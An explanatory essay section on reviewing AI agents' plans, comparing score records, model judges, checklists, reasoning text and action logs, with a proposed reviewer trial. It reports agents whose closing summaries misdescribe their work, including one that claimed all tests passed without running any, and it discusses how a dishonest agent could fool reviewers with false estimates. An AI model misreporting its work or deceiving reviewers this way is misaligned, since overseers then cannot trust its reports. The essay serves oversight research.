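The reviewer also has to look for a plan that isn't there. It helps to write down the obvious options before opening the record. One participant in the second of the three studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues complained that an agent's citations keep people on the agent's own path, and a list of plans can do the same. An engineer might think of a direct switch preceded by a full backup, which the old server can make while it is still running. Suppose this leaves 99.5% of the records recoverable, takes 20 minutes and costs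 $260:

direct switch with backup = 0.597 + 0.208 + 0.111 = 0.916

It beats plan B by 0.006 under the weights already in the record, and would leave 25,000 more records recoverable in a database of a million customers. The reviewer could not have found it by checking the two existing rows. A reviewer who can't think of an alternative can look at the organisation's standard procedure and the records of similar jobs, or ask a fresh copy of the model. Postponing the move is also an option.

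Finally, the reviewer compares the plan with what the agent did. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, analysed 5,851 sessions in which coding agents worked for real developers. Where the agents had stated a plan, they abandoned an average of 27.7% of its steps. Departing from the plan did not predict whether developers later changed the agent's code, so it wasn't in itself a sign of poor work. But a score applies to the plan as written, so if the agent skipped a planned backup, the recoverability estimate no longer applies to the move.

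The agent's closing summary is a poor substitute for the action log in this step. Agents mentioned only about one in 11 of their actions in their summaries. When they had departed from their plans, their summaries tended to resemble the plan more than the actions, although this measure was coarse because it compared only six broad types of action. In one session the agent wrote that all tests had passed, but the log showed only searches through the test files and no test run.

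Code can also remove each plan in turn to see whether the others change places and, once there are enough records, infer the weights from the choices. It can recompute the totals and the tie before the agent acts. The comparison with actual downtime can help only with the next move.

### Model judges with named criteria

An overseer with hundreds of records might have model judges read them first. In *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested whether named criteria help such judges find agents' errors. Each judge looked for one kind of problem, such as a poor plan, actions that don't follow the plan, wasted steps or misuse of a tool. The judges read 59 logs from a research agent, in which people had already marked 281 errors. For comparison, a single judge from an earlier benchmark looked for every kind of error at once.

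| Impact of the error | Errors marked by people | Caught by the separate judges | Caught by the single judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 57 | 46 | 13 |
| Medium | 95 | 92 | 39 |
| High | 129 | 129 | 102 |
| All | 281 | 267 | 154 |

The separate judges also pointed to the right place in the log for 241 errors, compared with 138 for the single judge. These differences are large, but the criteria may not explain all of them. Jia and colleagues had refined the separate judges' prompts on similar logs and included one or two worked examples. Together, the separate judges also read each log several times. The single judge had a description of the agent's design, but this raised its count only from 151 to 154.

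The judging was weakest on plans. The published rates imply that the judge for plan quality flagged 27 of the errors, only ten of which people had classed as planning errors, and missed five other planning errors. An overseer could therefore trust such a judge more to detect an error than to identify the plan as its cause. The comparison covers only errors that people had marked, so it does not measure how often the judges would flag sound work.

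These judges applied the criteria themselves to a full log after the event. The result supports giving reviewers a list of things to look for, but it is much weaker support for having the agent fill in the scores.

### Human reviewers and checklists

The last study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues comes closer to a test of score records. Twelve people judged whether a web-browsing agent had answered questions correctly, and half of the answers were wrong. For some questions, the participants had the agent's ordinary log of steps and screenshots. For others, they also had a checklist of what a correct answer required, with each requirement marked as met, unknown or contradicted, and a list of the assumptions the agent had made. The published averages imply these counts:

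| | Ordinary log | Log with checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Time taken to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |

The checklist made people faster and kept them from rejecting two correct answers, but they caught no more errors with it and were more confident when they missed one. Twelve people are too few to rule out a real benefit or harm. The false confidence probably arose because the researchers ticked a requirement whenever the agent wrote in its log that it had met it, even if it hadn't. This should still worry anyone designing a score record, because scores that an agent fills in itself also rest on its unchecked claims.

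Participants liked the list of assumptions. In the previous study, some had asked to see the options the agent had not taken, which a score record provides. People in that study who accepted a bad result often justified this by writing that the agent's process looked reasonable.

Plausible plans had a similar effect in a larger experiment. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) had 248 people work with agents on everyday tasks such as booking flights and paying by credit card. People who took part in the planning and execution could repair flawed plans and fix errors, which improved results on some tasks. But taking part did not make their trust match the quality of the outcome. It also took more mental effort, and people sometimes made a good plan worse.

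Making people answer questions about a plan has also had mixed results. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed AI-written plans and drafts for five tasks, three of which contained planted errors. One group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan's steps, another considered what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a control group did neither.

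Ghosh and colleagues recommend asking reviewers to look for assumptions, but the evidence for this design is limited. People who did this accepted the fewest flawed results, but the difference was statistically significant only when compared with people who answered the "what if" questions, not with those who had no questions. An analysis that adjusted for differences between participants even linked the assumption questions to less accurate reviews, but it also reversed the finding about which tasks were harder, so its results may have been coded backwards. Participants rated the combination of both exercises as the most helpful, though it did not significantly improve their accuracy, so asking reviewers whether they find a score record helpful would be a poor way to evaluate it.

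Ghosh and colleagues describe earlier studies in which explanations alone failed to stop people from following bad advice and sometimes made them more confident in it. In one of these studies, by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, people accepted less bad advice when the design forced them to think before agreeing, but they disliked the designs that worked best.

Reviewers may also trust a score record too much because its totals add up. In interviews with developers who use coding agents, Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that some treated passed tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, measured the harm this habit can do by having 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent that sometimes wrote faulty code. Although participants knew that the automatic checks covered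 only basic functions, they fixed only 28 of the 71 faults that the checks could not detect. In 79% of the cases where participants missed such a fault, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the hidden fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Part of that difference is the time it takes to repair code. Skill also mattered, since beginners fixed 17% of the hidden faults and advanced programmers fixed 57%.

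An obvious failure seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults when the task just before had visibly failed its checks, and 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The numbers are small, and the tasks varied a lot in difficulty. If the pattern holds, an overseer who adds bad plans to the queue to keep reviewers alert would have to do it often.

### Reasoning text and plain action logs

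A reviewer who spends time on a score record has less time to read the reasoning a model writes before it acts and the log of its actions.

| | Score record | Reasoning text | Action log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who produces it | The agent, the overseer and code, in varying shares | The agent | The software that runs the agent |
| Plans the agent rejected | Every plan on the list | Any that it happens to mention | Only those it tried |
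| Why it chose one | A trade-off the reviewer can recalculate | Considerations in its own words | Nothing directly |
| What the reviewer may miss | Anything without a column | Anything the agent left out or misdescribed | The purpose of each action |

Reasoning text can reveal an influence that the score record has no column for, but not reliably. In experiments by Betley and colleagues, some models admitted steering their estimates in favor of a good cause, but others wrote that they were ignoring the cause. Ren and colleagues treat reasoning as "a claim to test, not a record".

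Reviewers often have very little of the agent's reasoning to read. Only 670 of the 5,851 sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich analysed contained any reasoning text, and its median length was 40 characters, which suggests that the software stored summaries. A reviewer who has the full text can search it for plans and worries that the score record leaves out. For example, if the agent wrote about making a backup first but the record omits that plan, the reviewer can ask why.

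The action log is the best evidence of what happened, since the agent doesn't compose it. But logs are long, with a median of 59 actions per session in the same study, and the decisive action can be hard to find. Ren and colleagues cite a test on failed jobs by teams of agents, in which the best method identified the agent responsible 53.5% of the time but the decisive step only 14.2% of the time. A log of the database move would contain the command that started the direct switch, but it wouldn't show that the agent had considered a staged copy. A reviewer needs both the score record, which shows the options the agent considered, and the log, which shows whether the agent did what the record describes.

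### Logging and oversight under the EU AI Act

Under Article 12 of the EU AI Act, as published in 2024, a high-risk system's automatic logs must help people spot situations in which the system could become dangerous and monitor it once it is in use. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, the article sets minimum contents, such as the start and end of each use and the input that led to a match. Article 12 does not require event logs to give reasons, list alternatives or include scores. A separate article gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation from the organisation using the system.

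Under Article 14, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. They must also remain aware of the tendency to rely on machines too much, which the Act calls automation bias. A score record could help them interpret the output, but it could make automation bias worse if it affects reviewers as the checklist did.

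These duties don't apply yet. According to *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament research briefing updated in October 2026, they start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An agent that moves an ordinary company's customer database would probably not count as high-risk. The technical standards meant to explain how to comply are also late. The first, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, and the others were still in development.

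### A trial of score records

None of the studies described here compared reviewers who had an agent's scored plans with reviewers who had no scores. Such a trial would not be hard to run.

1. Prepare 20 jobs like the database move, each with the agent's list of plans and its choice. In four of them, the chosen plan is one that independent engineers agree should not go ahead. Two of these four bad plans have a fault that is visible in the score record, such as a recoverability estimate of 80%. The other two have a fault that the record hides behind a false estimate or a missing criterion.

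2. Assign working engineers at random to one of three groups. The prose group sees the chosen plan and the agent's written case for it. The alternatives group also sees the rejected plans and all the estimates, but no scores, weights or totals. The record group sees everything. Without the alternatives group, nobody could tell whether a benefit came from the scoring or just from seeing the other plans.

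3. Have each engineer approve or stop every plan and rate their confidence, while software records the time. Half of each group gets one minute per plan and the other half gets as long as it likes. This would show whether the record helps a hurried reviewer, and whether any benefit comes only from people reading for longer.

4. Count the bad plans that each group stops (detections) and the sound plans it stops by mistake (false alarms).

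Both counts matter because a record could simply make people more suspicious. A standard measure from psychology separates suspicion from skill:

discrimination = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 10% becomes −1.28. With invented results:

| | Bad plans stopped | Sound plans stopped | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
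| Prose group | 50% | 10% | 1.28 |
| Record group | 60% | 20% | 1.09 |

The record group stops more bad plans but is worse at telling them from sound ones. If 20 of every 1,000 plans were bad, reviewers with the record would stop two more of them and hold up 98 more sound plans. Those extra delays might be acceptable for protecting a customer database, but not for booking flights.

The trial would need far more people than the 12 who tested the checklist. It would need about 155 engineers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share of bad plans stopped, assuming a correlation of 0.2 between one person's results on different bad plans. Comparing the one-minute reviewers separately would require more engineers.

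A study should report results for visible and hidden faults separately. If the record group stopped more of the bad plans with visible faults and fewer of those with hidden ones, its overall detection rate might not change, even though the record had made reviewers better at catching honest mistakes and easier for a dishonest agent to fool.
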